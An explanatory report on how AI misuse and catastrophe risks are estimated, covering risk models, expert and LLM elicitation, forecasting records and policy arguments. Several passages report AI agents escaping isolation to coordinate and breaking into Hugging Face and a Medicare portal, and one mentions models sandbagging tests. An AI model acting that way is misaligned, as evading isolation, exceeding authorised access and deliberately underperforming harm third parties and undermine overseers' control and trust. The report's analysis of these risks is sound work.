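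SaferAI ran the models at two levels of AI ability. The first represented the best systems of October 2025, which could solve roughly half of Cybench and an eighth of BountyBench. The second represented a hypothetical system that had mastered both benchmarks. At the first level, estimated risk was above the baseline in seven of the nine scenarios, with the largest increase in the amateur's invoice fraud. Estimates were higher still at the second level. In some scenarios the increase came mainly from AI bringing in more attackers, while in others it came mainly from attacks becoming more likely to succeed or more damaging.

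In two scenarios, state espionage and ransomware against large companies, estimated risk was lower with the AI of October 2025 than with no AI. The simulated experts said this was because unreliable AI tools would hinder skilled attackers. SaferAI also found a statistical cause, which was that the simulated experts often gave narrower and more symmetrical ranges than the baseline had, and this lowers the mean. In the earlier damage example, keeping the best guess at €2 million but narrowing the limits to €1.5 million and €2.5 million cuts the mean from €3 million to €2 million. Some of the estimated drop in risk may therefore have come from the shape of the simulated experts' ranges.

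Human and simulated experts both estimated the ransomware scenario, so their answers can be compared. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. Multiplying such estimates widens the gap. If the number of attackers, the attempts per attacker and the damage were all 70% lower, their product would be 97% lower. In the full model, the human experts' estimates implied a much larger increase in risk than the simulated experts' did, in places more than ten times as large.

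The two groups also expressed uncertainty differently. The human experts' estimates of total risk had longer upper tails when the imagined AI was more capable, which makes sense because nobody had yet seen such systems. The simulated experts' estimates did not show this pattern. For some factors, the simulated experts even gave AI a smaller effect at a higher level of ability, although a model at that level can by definition do everything a less capable one can.

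Some of the human answers were also odd. One expert apparently overlooked the no-AI baseline and gave a value for one factor that was only a third of it, and another gave the same answer for every level of ability. Since there are no outcomes to check against, the comparison can show only how far the two groups agreed, and both could be wrong.

SaferAI advises against using the exact figures for decisions and considers them more useful for comparing risks. It assumes that attackers have full access to a model's dangerous abilities and that defenders do not adapt. A provider whose safeguards stop most attackers would have to add a factor for those safeguards, and estimating it would require more judgement.

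### Asking for the outcome directly

The alternative is to ask experts for the final figure. Halstead and Righetti (2026) used both methods in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*. They work at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, and ran their survey with the Forecasting Research Institute. A worm is a malicious program that spreads from one computer to another by itself. Halstead and Righetti estimate that NotPetya, a worm released in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage.

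Respondents were asked to compare two situations. In the first, AI improves no further. In the second, a study finds that AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled lone hackers to develop an "elite exploit" within three months. An elite exploit is code that can take control of widely used software without the victim doing anything. By default, respondents were to assume that anyone could download the AI model and that it had no safeguards.

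Experts directly estimated the probability that at least one worm would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026. Their median estimate was roughly three times as high in the second situation as in the first. Their median estimate of total yearly damage from such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars.

These results come from few people. The first wave, in July and August 2025, had 21 respondents. Eight were cybersecurity experts, two of whom completed a shorter version, and 13 were "superforecasters", people with excellent records in geopolitical forecasting tournaments. A second wave that winter had 13 superforecasters but only four experts, and covered only attackers' capability and willingness.

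Halstead and Righetti list several other weaknesses. They recruited experts who were easy to reach, some of whom had commented on drafts of the report. Respondents could not discuss and revise their answers. Many questions were about hypothetical situations, so nobody will be able to score the answers. Halstead and Righetti recommend treating the figures as guides to the order of magnitude.

The survey also became outdated quickly. The median expert expected AI to reach the specified level of ability in 2031, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2029. Halstead and Righetti now think both dates look too late, because Anthropic's Claude Mythos dramatically improved exploit development in 2026.

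The threefold increase describes how much the risk would rise if AI reached that level and anyone could use it freely. A regulator could easily misread it as a forecast. Suppose the probability were 2% without the new ability and 6% with it, and AI had a one in two chance of reaching that level in time. The overall probability would then be 4%, only twice the starting figure.

Asking directly makes it easier to recruit a large panel, because each respondent gives a couple of answers instead of SaferAI's 50. Respondents can also allow for routes to disaster that a risk model leaves out. But nobody sees how they reached their answers, so a threefold increase could mean that they expected more attackers, more capable attackers or both.

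In the other half of the study, Halstead and Righetti built a small risk model that multiplies the capability of five classes of attacker by their willingness to attack and by the likely damage. They supplied the damage figure themselves and asked respondents to estimate capability and willingness. The typical expert and the typical superforecaster broadly agreed on the size of the risk, but respondents disagreed sharply about how willing states would be to release a worm and how capable middle-ranking attackers were. People can therefore reach similar risk estimates for different reasons, and new evidence about one of those reasons should change some people's estimates much more than others'.

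In the risk model, the new ability added roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year to expected damage. This figure covers only the first major worm of the year, while the direct estimate of total damage covers all of them, so the two results are only a loose check on each other.

### How shared errors multiply

Risk models can also turn several modest errors into a large one, because they multiply their inputs. Suppose that in the invented case the panel underestimated the chance of success at each of the four steps by a factor of 1.5. The true chances are then 0.75, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.375, none of which would look absurd beside the original values. Multiplied together, they give a 15% chance of success instead of 3%, an error of 1.5⁴, or about 5. The yearly harm is then about €30 million instead of €6 million. If the panel had also underestimated the number of attackers, the attempts and the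 damage by the same factor, the true harm would exceed €100 million.

Errors like these can easily share a cause. Every estimate that depends on a benchmark will be too low if the score understates what the AI model can do. This can happen because the testers failed to bring out its full ability or because the model deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Murray and colleagues describe this problem as a massive common cause of underestimation across all their risk models, and expect it would outweigh any other parameter if they included it. Experts who read the same evidence and take part in the same discussion can also pick up the same mistake.

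Errors with separate causes distort the risk estimate less because they partly cancel. Suppose each of the four estimates is equally likely to be too low or too high by a factor of 1.5. The table compares independent errors with errors that all go in the same direction.

| True yearly harm | Chance if errors are independent | Chance if errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| €1.2 million | 6% | 50% |
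| €2.7 million | 25% | 0% |
| €6 million | 38% | 0% |
| €13.5 million | 25% | 0% |
| €30.4 million | 6% | 50% |

If the errors are independent, the most likely result is two estimates too high and two too low, which leaves the total exactly right. Shared errors always make the total wrong by a factor of five. The chance of €30 million in harm is then one in two, but a simulation that assumes independence would put it at about one in 16.

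It would also underestimate the average. The mean is about €8.3 million in the independent column and about €15.8 million in the shared column, because multiplying €6 million by five adds far more than dividing it by five subtracts.

Real errors usually fall between these extremes. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition. If each of *n* factors has an error with standard deviation σ on the logarithmic scale, and any two errors have correlation ρ, the standard deviation of the total error is

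σ × √(*n* + *n*(*n* − 1)ρ).

When four factors are multiplied, the log error of the product has a standard deviation of 2σ if the factors' errors are independent and 4σ if they are fully shared, where σ is the standard deviation of each factor's log error. If each factor is typically off by a multiple of 1.5, the product is typically off by a multiple of 2.3 when the errors are independent, 3.6 when their correlation is 0.5, and 5.1 when they are fully shared.

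SaferAI's method accounts for some kinds of dependence. Experts estimate the chance of each step assuming that the attackers have completed the previous one, so their estimates can account for the fact that a gang skilled enough to break into a network is also more likely to succeed once inside. Each run of the simulation uses a single expert's answers, which keeps a generally pessimistic expert's high estimates together.

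Neither device helps with a mistake that all the experts share. For a given expert and level of AI ability, the simulation draws each factor separately. The method also leaves out some links between factors. For example, Murray and colleagues note that better odds of success should attract more attackers, which their models do not capture.

Halstead and Righetti argue for keeping risk models simple, partly because a model with more factors is more likely to include correlated ones that amplify its error. Yet merging the four steps into one question would not remove the shared cause of error. An expert misled by a poor test of the AI model could still put the overall chance of success at 3% when it is really 15%.

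### Whether splitting up the estimate helps

Defenders of risk models reply that splitting up an estimate shows where experts disagree, so that they can correct the estimate. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* gives this as a main reason for publishing detailed figures despite their uncertainty. Murray and colleagues add that a prediction of ten times more damage is easier to prove wrong than a prediction of "significantly" more damage.

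A risk model that splits the estimate into steps works well if at least one expert has the right numbers. If one panel member arrives at a total of €6 million and another at €30 million, a provider that asked only for totals would know little more than that they differed by a factor of five. With a risk model, it could also see that they gave the third step probabilities of 0.6 and 0.9. In 20 controlled trials of that step, the first expert would expect about 12 successes and the second about 18. If 18 trials succeed, the provider can change the first expert's 0.6 to 0.9, which raises that expert's total to €9 million.

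The panel gains more by asking why the first expert was wrong. If the expert relied on a test in which the AI model underperformed, the panel has reason to revisit the other three steps too. Correcting those brings the total to €30 million. If the experts had been asked directly for the total, the panel would have had no obvious place to start revising it.

The reply fails if the whole panel makes the same mistake. Everyone then writes 0.6 for the third step, and the facilitator sees no disagreement to discuss. An outside reviewer may not catch it either. The reviewer in SaferAI's test judged a 1.7-fold inflation only "a little high". A reviewer who takes one step at a time could let four 1.5-fold errors pass because each looks tolerable. A second panel or a direct estimate of the total would help only if it did not rest on the same faulty evidence. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that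 two methods can agree and both be wrong.

Only outside evidence can therefore reveal a shared mistake, and how much of it exists depends on the scenario. In the invented case, a year with 15 successful attacks instead of the expected three would be hard to miss if victims reported them. For one of its ransomware scenarios, SaferAI expects that once AI masters BountyBench, attacks per group will rise enough for security companies to notice, although it would be hard to prove that AI was the cause. SaferAI also hopes to publish predictions before uplift studies, which compare how well people perform a task with and without AI.

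A few years without a mass-casualty attack would reveal little about whether the overall estimate is right. If the provider's estimate of 0.5% a year were too low by the same factor of five, the true figure would be about 2.5%, and such a period would be likely either way. Only the individual steps can be tested before a disaster, which is the best argument for dividing the estimate into steps. Laboratory tests can correct some of them, but the number of groups that will attempt an attack remains a judgement however finely the analyst divides the rest.

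A provider can still show how much a shared error would matter by recalculating the result with all the uncertain steps moved in the same direction. In the invented case, this turns a single figure of €6 million into a range from €1.2 million to €30 million.

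## How accurate elicited probabilities have been

Measuring how often experts are wrong requires questions with known answers. The longest record of experts answering such questions comes from fields outside AI, including volcanology, public health and nuclear safety.

### Cooke's classical model

Most of that record comes from the classical model, a form of structured elicitation that the risk analyst Roger Cooke and two colleagues proposed in 1988. Experts answer the client's questions and also calibration questions, usually about ten, from their own field, whose true values the organisers already know or will learn before the study ends. General-knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, are unsuitable for calibration because experts answer them no better than other people do, and their answers do not predict how well they will judge matters in their own field.

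For each question, an expert gives a median and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. Cooke's statistical accuracy score measures what earlier sections called calibration. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, illustrate it with ten questions. On average, one true value would fall outside a perfectly calibrated expert's ranges. Three or more would fall outside by chance 7% of the time, so an expert with three misses scores about 0.07. An expert with four misses scores 0.01, and one with five scores 0.002. The full version of the score also checks whether the true values fall evenly on both sides of the medians.

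A second score, informativeness, rewards narrow ranges. The analyst multiplies it by the statistical accuracy score and weights each expert by the result, giving no weight to anyone whose statistical accuracy falls below a cutoff. Experts cannot gain much by giving recklessly narrow ranges, because informativeness typically varies within a panel by a factor of about three, while statistical accuracy varies by factors of thousands or more.

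Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes. Nine specialists answered 13 calibration questions on topics such as the 2006 commercial fish catch, for which US agencies had not yet published figures. Their statistical accuracy scores ranged from about one in a billion to 0.45. The panel scored 0.044 when the specialists were weighted equally and 0.93 when they were weighted by performance, which gave all the weight to two of them. Both methods gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the ranges were on average 34% wider with equal weights.

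### Scores from 49 professional studies

Colson and Cooke reviewed 33 professional applications of the classical model with 322 experts. By the usual 5% standard, they could reject the hypothesis of statistical accuracy for 233 experts, while 87 passed. About a third of the experts scored below 0.0001, and in roughly one study in five, no expert passed. *Expert Judgment and the Inevitability of Validation* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2019) extended the record to 49 studies and 516 experts, of whom 133 (26%) passed. If all 516 had been well calibrated, about 490 would have passed.

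Performance weights look very good when the analyst tests them on the same questions used to set them, as in the Great Lakes study. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, therefore held some questions back for testing. When a study had ten questions, they used eight to set the weights and the other two to test them, and repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight. Performance-weighted panels beat equally weighted ones on the combined score in 26 of the 33 studies, and in 42 of 49 in the larger collection.

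The advantage of performance weighting came from narrower ranges. Performance-weighted panels were slightly less statistically accurate, averaging 0.43 across the 49 studies against 0.54 for equally weighted panels. A regulator who mainly wants a statistically accurate range therefore gains little from performance weights, but one who wants the best single estimate may gain more. Compared with averaging the experts' medians, taking the median of a performance-weighted panel reduced error by 58%, while combining the experts' full distributions with equal weights reduced it by 29%.

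Cooke co-wrote all three reviews of his own method, and other analysts have found less benefit from it. Lin and Cheng reported an advantage for weighting in 28 older studies but no significant difference when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke reply that the test Lin and Cheng used, which removes one question at a time, is biased against weighting.

There is firmer evidence that some experts are better than others. Cooke and colleagues shuffled the answers within each panel 1,000 times, creating imaginary experts who differed only by chance. The real panel's average accuracy landed in the top 5% of shuffled results in 20 of the 49 studies, when chance alone would have put it there in two or three.

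### From fish catches to catastrophes

These scores measure how well experts estimated quantities such as catches, costs and infection rates. The studies did not score experts on small probabilities, such as 0.5%, that they assigned to events. The most extreme values experts usually gave were their 5th and 95th percentiles. If an expert is calibrated, on average one true value in ten will fall outside that range, so a test with ten questions cannot show whether the expert can tell a 0.5% chance from a 5% chance.

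The results still count against trusting an untested panel. About three in four of the experts gave inaccurate ranges, even though they were established specialists who often had related data. People estimating the chance of an attack that has never happened have less to work from, so they are unlikely to do better. A provider that reports a panel's figure without any calibration questions is asking the AI Office to assume that its experts are like the one in four who gave accurate ranges.

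Some parts of a risk scenario may lie beyond anyone's expertise. Colson and Cooke's 2018 review gives the toxicity of a new substance in humans as an example of an ideal subject for elicitation, since it can be measured in principle but not in practice. The review also repeats a warning from the risk analyst Granger Morgan that predictive expertise may not exist for outcomes that depend heavily on behaviour. A virologist's judgement of whether a beginner could grow a pathogen is similar to the toxicity example, but how many groups will decide to try is closer to the kind of outcome Morgan warned about, because it depends on their behaviour.

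### The forecasting tournament

For AI, the largest scored exercise is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular threats and superforecasters. According to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. The groups disagreed most about AI. Longterm Wiki, an online reference work, gives the medians for extinction caused by AI as 3% and 0.38%. Participants could earn money by persuading one another, but few changed their minds.

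FRI has since scored the 38 of the 172 questions whose answers are known. Participants underestimated progress on all four of the scored questions about AI. The table shows the probabilities each group had given to what happened, as reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
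| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

How strongly these results count against the superforecasters depends on how closely the four outcomes were linked. If the outcomes were independent, the superforecasters' forecasts imply a probability of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. If fast progress in AI drove all four, the superforecasters made one mistake rather than four, and the implied probability could have been as high as 1 in 43. The second case is closer to the truth, because the same models tend to improve on every test at once.

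Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The median of the participants' forecasts was considerably more accurate than individual forecasts but did not clearly beat the trend rule. FRI attributes part of this result to the kind of question asked. Many questions concerned improbable events that did not happen, and a rule that always predicts no change gets those right without any forecasting skill.

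Even if skill on short-run questions does carry over to catastrophes, a regulator could not use the tournament's scores to choose between 3% and 0.38%. FRI found correlations close to zero between short-run accuracy and beliefs about long-run risk. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

Comments under FRI's announcement raise two further problems. First, members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower when asked for odds instead of a percentage. An FRI employee replied that the size of the effect had surprised the team, that it was probably smaller among tournament participants, and that researchers have hardly studied forecasts of very low probabilities. Second, about half the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the final expert figures come from the people most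 willing to spend months on the subject.

### Epidemics and laboratory skills

In 2025 FRI asked more directly about the kind of harm that providers must assess. For *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards*, 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 generalist forecasters estimated the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people. The median expert put it at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test.

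Most participants did not expect a model to outperform humans on that test until after 2030, but one had already done so by the time the study came out. The forecasts in the worm survey by Halstead and Righetti were wrong in the same way. In the epidemic study, the 0.3% estimate was for a world without the listed capabilities, but at least one of them already existed. The 1.5% estimate assumed several together, so neither figure gives the experts' estimate for the real situation in 2025.

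Experts can also overestimate AI. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters to predict the results of a randomised trial in which some participants attempted laboratory tasks with language models and others had only the internet. The median forecast was that 12% of the internet-only group would succeed at three core tasks and that mid-2025 models would raise this to 27%. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that the actual rates were 7% without the models and 5% with them. Superforecasters' predictions were closer than those of specialists in biosecurity and virology.

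Forecasters have underestimated how quickly models would improve on tests and, in this trial, overestimated how much the models help people with laboratory work. A regulator who doubled every expert estimate to allow for fast progress would correct the first error but worsen the second. The trial's results also date quickly, because it tested models that providers have since replaced several times.

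### A panel of 272

The largest expert panel on AI risk also produced some of the highest probabilities. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, questioned 272 experts in three Delphi rounds between September and November 2025. For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. When they assumed that nobody would adopt new AI-specific safeguards, the average probability of the top level, catastrophe, exceeded 10% for 18 risks, reaching 21.5% for AI with dangerous capabilities and 21% for weapons and cyberattacks. When they assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards, both averages fell to 12%, and the average for every risk was still at least 5%.

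The definition of catastrophe accounts for part of this. It covers more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or an intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation, such as the collapse of democratic norms. Experts who gave the same figure may therefore have imagined quite different events. Saeri and colleagues note that forecasting tournaments with a far stricter definition, 800 million deaths, produced probabilities between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030. A provider could not use the 21% instead of its own 0.5% for an attack with a thousand deaths, because the two figures describe different events over different periods.

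The choice of experts probably raised the figures too. Participants rated only the risks they knew about, so between 34 and 163 people rated each one. Some had put themselves forward, and Saeri and colleagues warn that such people may be more worried than their peers. They also warn that AI risk specialists may be less well calibrated than practised forecasters. They describe their figures as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies.

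The 21.5% average has a reported 95% confidence interval of 16.9% to 26.4%. This interval indicates how much the average might change with another group of similar experts. Ten times as many participants would narrow it to about a third of its width without making the average more accurate.

We may not know whether the panel was right even after the five years end. If 18 risks each had an independent 10% chance of catastrophe, the chance of at least one would be 85%, and five years without a catastrophe would be strong evidence against the panel's estimates. But Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability, and they expect catastrophes to be correlated. In the extreme case, where the less likely catastrophes happen only if the most likely one does, the chance of no catastrophe would be about 79%.

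### Language models as experts

Researchers have also tested simulated experts, like those SaferAI used, on questions with known answers. In *Scalable Delphi* (February 2026), Tobias Lorenz and Mario Fritz gave panels of five simulated experts the published scores of AI agents on three cybersecurity benchmarks, held one score back and asked the panel to estimate it. With the two leading models they tested, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the average error was between 4.5 and 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 points for guessing the mean of the other scores. The panels did much worse when Lorenz and Fritz hid the names of the agents and benchmarks, so the estimates relied on information the models already had about those agents and benchmarks.

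The stated ranges were less reliable. They contained the true value in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Lorenz and Fritz advise against reading them as calibrated intervals.

The task was also easier than estimating the risk of a catastrophe, because the panel could see how similar agents had scored. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the agent whose score was withheld had outperformed every agent the panel could see. Risk estimates for new models routinely require that kind of extrapolation. When Lorenz and Fritz repeated a well-known elicitation on melting ice sheets, the simulated experts' median for sea-level rise by 2050 under strong warming was about 65 mm, roughly half the human experts' 120 mm.

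*Scalable Delphi* compares estimates from a GPT-5.1 panel with those of two human panels from an earlier SaferAI study. The panels estimated the chance that an attacker would succeed in developing malware with the help of AI models at five levels of ability. The two human panels differed by 16.6 percentage points on average, with one lower at every level, while the GPT-5.1 panel differed from the higher human panel by only 5 points. A provider that had consulted only one human panel would have had no sign that a second would disagree by so much.

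Simulated panels are easy to rerun, which helped to explain a disagreement about ransom payments. Most of the simulated experts had multiplied the typical ransom by the chance that a victim pays, although the question was only about victims who do pay. With clearer wording, GPT-5.1's estimates came within 6% of the human median. A simulated panel can therefore help to find ambiguous questions, even if its estimates aren't trusted.

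### Why agreement is not accuracy

In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (November 2026), Kauk asked 241 language models for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent disempowerment. The median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 3.5% to 15.8%. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had answered the same question, the median was 5%, and the middle 90% of answers ranged from 0% to 70%. The most recently released models agreed with one another even more closely than the full set of models did.

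The models' close agreement is weaker evidence of accuracy than the same agreement among 241 independent estimates would be, because the models learned from overlapping collections of text, including published surveys of experts. Surveys, experts or forecasters came up in 18% of their explanations. Kauk concludes that the answers are unlikely to be independent judgements and that AI systems may convey a consensus that does not exist among humans.

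A standard formula shows how little such a crowd can add. If the errors of *n* experts all have the same variance and any two have correlation ρ, their average is only as reliable as the average of

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent experts. With 241 models and a correlation of 0.5, that comes to two. Even at a correlation of 0.1 it is fewer than ten. The value of ρ for these models is unknown, because nobody can observe their errors. The formula also leaves out any bias common to the whole group, which averaging does not reduce at all.

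Human experts share sources too. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a report from GovAI, uses tests of AI models to estimate yearly deaths from epidemics started by lone attackers. Six specialists and five superforecasters who reviewed the report gave similar medians, all with high uncertainty. They had just read its argument and figures, so their agreement shows that informed readers found the estimate reasonable. It would be stronger evidence if they had given their numbers before reading it.

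Disagreement is easier to interpret, because when two panels give probabilities for the same event that differ by a factor of ten, at least one panel must be badly wrong. In the tournament, that was the experts, the superforecasters, or both.

### How many events a test would need

The direct way to check low probabilities is to collect many of them and count how often the events occur. Suppose experts give each of 100 independent events a 1% chance, and none happens. If 1% was right, this result had a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. If the true chance was 3%, it had a probability of

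0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.048.

If experts give each of 100 events a 1% chance and none occurs, the record only just rules out, at the usual 5% level, that the true chances were three times as high. It provides almost no evidence on whether the experts' estimates were too high. The probability of seeing no events was 90% if the true chance of each was 0.1%, and 37% if it was 1%, so the record favours 0.1% over 1% by less than three to one.

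It would take about 200 independent trials without an attack to rule out that the true probability is three times the provider's 0.5% estimate. A single catastrophic scenario provides at most one trial a year, and the years are not comparable. Pooling scenarios helps less when they share causes. If 100 AI catastrophes would all follow from the same failure, they amount to one trial, and even if each had a 3% chance, a year without any of them would be 97% likely.

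An actual catastrophe would be far more informative, but the AI Office cannot wait for that evidence. If one occurred, the credibility of an expert who had said 5% would rise tenfold relative to that of an expert who had said 0.5%.

### Checking the parts

Uplift experiments are the cleanest way to test single factors in a risk model. The laboratory trial whose result FRI's forecasters mispredicted tested one such factor, the chance that a person with a given AI model completes a given task. The trial had a control group, which real attacks lack.

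Such trials can easily miss an effect when successes are rare. With a 7% success rate in the control group, researchers would need about 300 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that AI had doubled it. A trial also cannot show how many people would attempt an attack or how far a pathogen would spread. The forecasters' median estimate for the AI group had been about five times too high, yet after seeing the results, most of them lowered their forecasts of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 only slightly. They seem to have taken the trial's limits into account. Another explanation is that they had never built the overall forecast from its parts, so correcting one part would hardly change it.

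Backtesting means running a risk model on a past period and comparing the result with what happened. It works best for cyberattacks, because insurers, police and security companies record losses every year. For example, an analyst could set SaferAI's ransomware model to the AI abilities of 2024 and compare its output with that year's attacks, payments and damage. This would test the baseline values for common crimes much better than it would test AI's contribution, because few records show whether the attackers used AI, and experts who already know how the year turned out may fit their answers to it.

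Backtests are also unreliable for the largest losses. If a worm that causes $10 billion in damage has a 5% chance of appearing each year, the expected loss is $500 million a year. Ten years of records will contain no such worm 60% of the time, making the correct model look far too pessimistic. If one appears, the recorded average rises to $1 billion a year, and the same model's estimate looks too low.

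For loss of control over AI, the incidents and near misses that came to light in 2026 are the nearest thing to frequency data. In July, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August by the evaluation group METR, reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been communicating. About 700 of them took part in the attack. By mid-October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026).

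These cases are good evidence about whether a step in a risk scenario can happen. Before July, an expert might have put a very low probability on isolated agents finding a way to cooperate against an outside company. That expert now has to revise the estimate and should recheck any others that relied on isolation.

The published cases are much weaker evidence about rates. They do not come with a count of comparable runs in which nothing went wrong. The 700 agents were in contact with one another, so they are closer to one event than to 700. If an analyst treats the breach as the only event of its kind in one year, the 95% confidence interval for the yearly rate is about 0.025 to 5.6, or once in 40 years to more than five times a year. Late disclosure also distorts the count. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June, but the government learned of it only in September,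 as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Test conditions make the rates even harder to apply to ordinary use. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a hacking exercise, where an attack is more likely than in ordinary office work. Nuclear regulators can estimate how likely a near miss was to become an accident because they know which barriers remained and have data on how often those barriers fail. Whether the Hugging Face breach would have led to a disaster depends on what the agents would have tried next and who would have stopped them, and an analyst would have to ask experts about both.

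## Arguments that such figures should not guide policy, and the replies

Even a careful panel's probability estimate may be a poor basis for policy, either because it is likely to be wrong or because the people burdened by the policy cannot examine the reasons for it. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make both objections to forecasts of human extinction from AI.

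### Three ways to justify a probability

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a forecaster trying to convince a sceptic. The forecaster can appeal to similar past cases, a reliable model of how the event would happen, or personal judgement.

Car insurers can estimate risk well from past cases. Two insurers with different sets of drivers might get estimates that differ by 20%, which is close enough for setting a premium. For extinction caused by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor reject them all because none shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

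A good model can make up for a lack of observed cases. Astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts, so they can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones that nobody has seen. Data from nuclear tests help them work out how big an asteroid would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. The risk from AI depends on technical progress and on what governments do, and nobody has a comparable model of either.

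The remaining basis for such figures is personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". In the Forecasting Research Institute's tournament, the middle half of the AI experts' estimates of extinction by 2100 ran from 0.25% to 12%. Narayanan and Kapoor say the written reasons were mostly speculation anyone might offer.

A forecaster who cannot explain an estimate might ask to be trusted because of past accuracy. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that nobody could detect a habit of overestimating rare events from such a record. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, and the other raises anything below 1% to 1%. The two forecast different events, whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Under a standard scoring rule, each would need to make about a hundred million forecasts before the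 more accurate one was 95% likely to be ahead.

This exaggerates the difficulty, because most of the hundred million questions are needed to average out the luck that comes from the two forecasters predicting different events. If both answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough. Only about 1,000 of those would concern events with a probability below 1%, so a test limited to such events would need only that many. An analyst could assemble 1,000 questions about equipment failures, but nobody could do so for AI catastrophes, so the conclusion still holds for the provider's 0.5%.

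The second half of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is about legitimacy. They hold that a liberal state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If a government stops companies from releasing AI models for anyone to download, it has to explain why to the people who are worse off as a result. It can do this only if the forecaster has explained the estimate to the government. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, so they set aside the possibility that forecasters underestimate the risk.

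Critics also worry about what happens when a government multiplies a doubtful probability by an enormous loss. For example, the mathematician Timothy Gowers writes in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians could reduce the risk of extinction by 0.1%, the expected saving would be more than eight million lives. If the true reduction were 0.001%, the saving would be about 80,000 lives, and a government could not determine from evidence which figure to use.

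Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones, such as scores on well-designed tests. They also think forecasts can inform lower-stakes policies and companies' private decisions.

### What Narayanan and Kapoor have said since

They restated the argument in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, and added that the effects of policies are as uncertain as the risks. Limiting powerful AI to a few companies might prevent a catastrophe, or it might make one more likely by creating single points of failure. They recommend policies that help gather evidence and increase society's resilience, meaning its capacity to absorb shocks.

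The incidents of 2026 changed some of Kapoor and Narayanan's views. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they admit that they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They also underestimated how quickly AI could improve at cybersecurity. They now call for urgent action against AI-enabled cyberattacks, although they say nobody can yet be certain that AI will favour attackers over defenders. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argued in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026) for a broad portfolio of defences centred on resilience.

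The call for urgent action cites "enough evidence" but gives no probability. This is consistent with their earlier position, since they had always favoured defences against specific risks, and the evidence now includes real break-ins. It also shows that a government can have good reason to act without a number. But whether evidence is enough depends on the measure and the burden it imposes, and someone who thought such attacks had a one-in-a-million chance of becoming widespread would be unlikely to call for urgent action.

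### The case for stating a number

The dispute over publicly stated probabilities resumed in autumn 2026. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that the public would take this for an expert estimate backed by evidence. In October, Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Chivers (2026), in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, reported that the researcher Paul Christiano instead described a "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI in the very near term.

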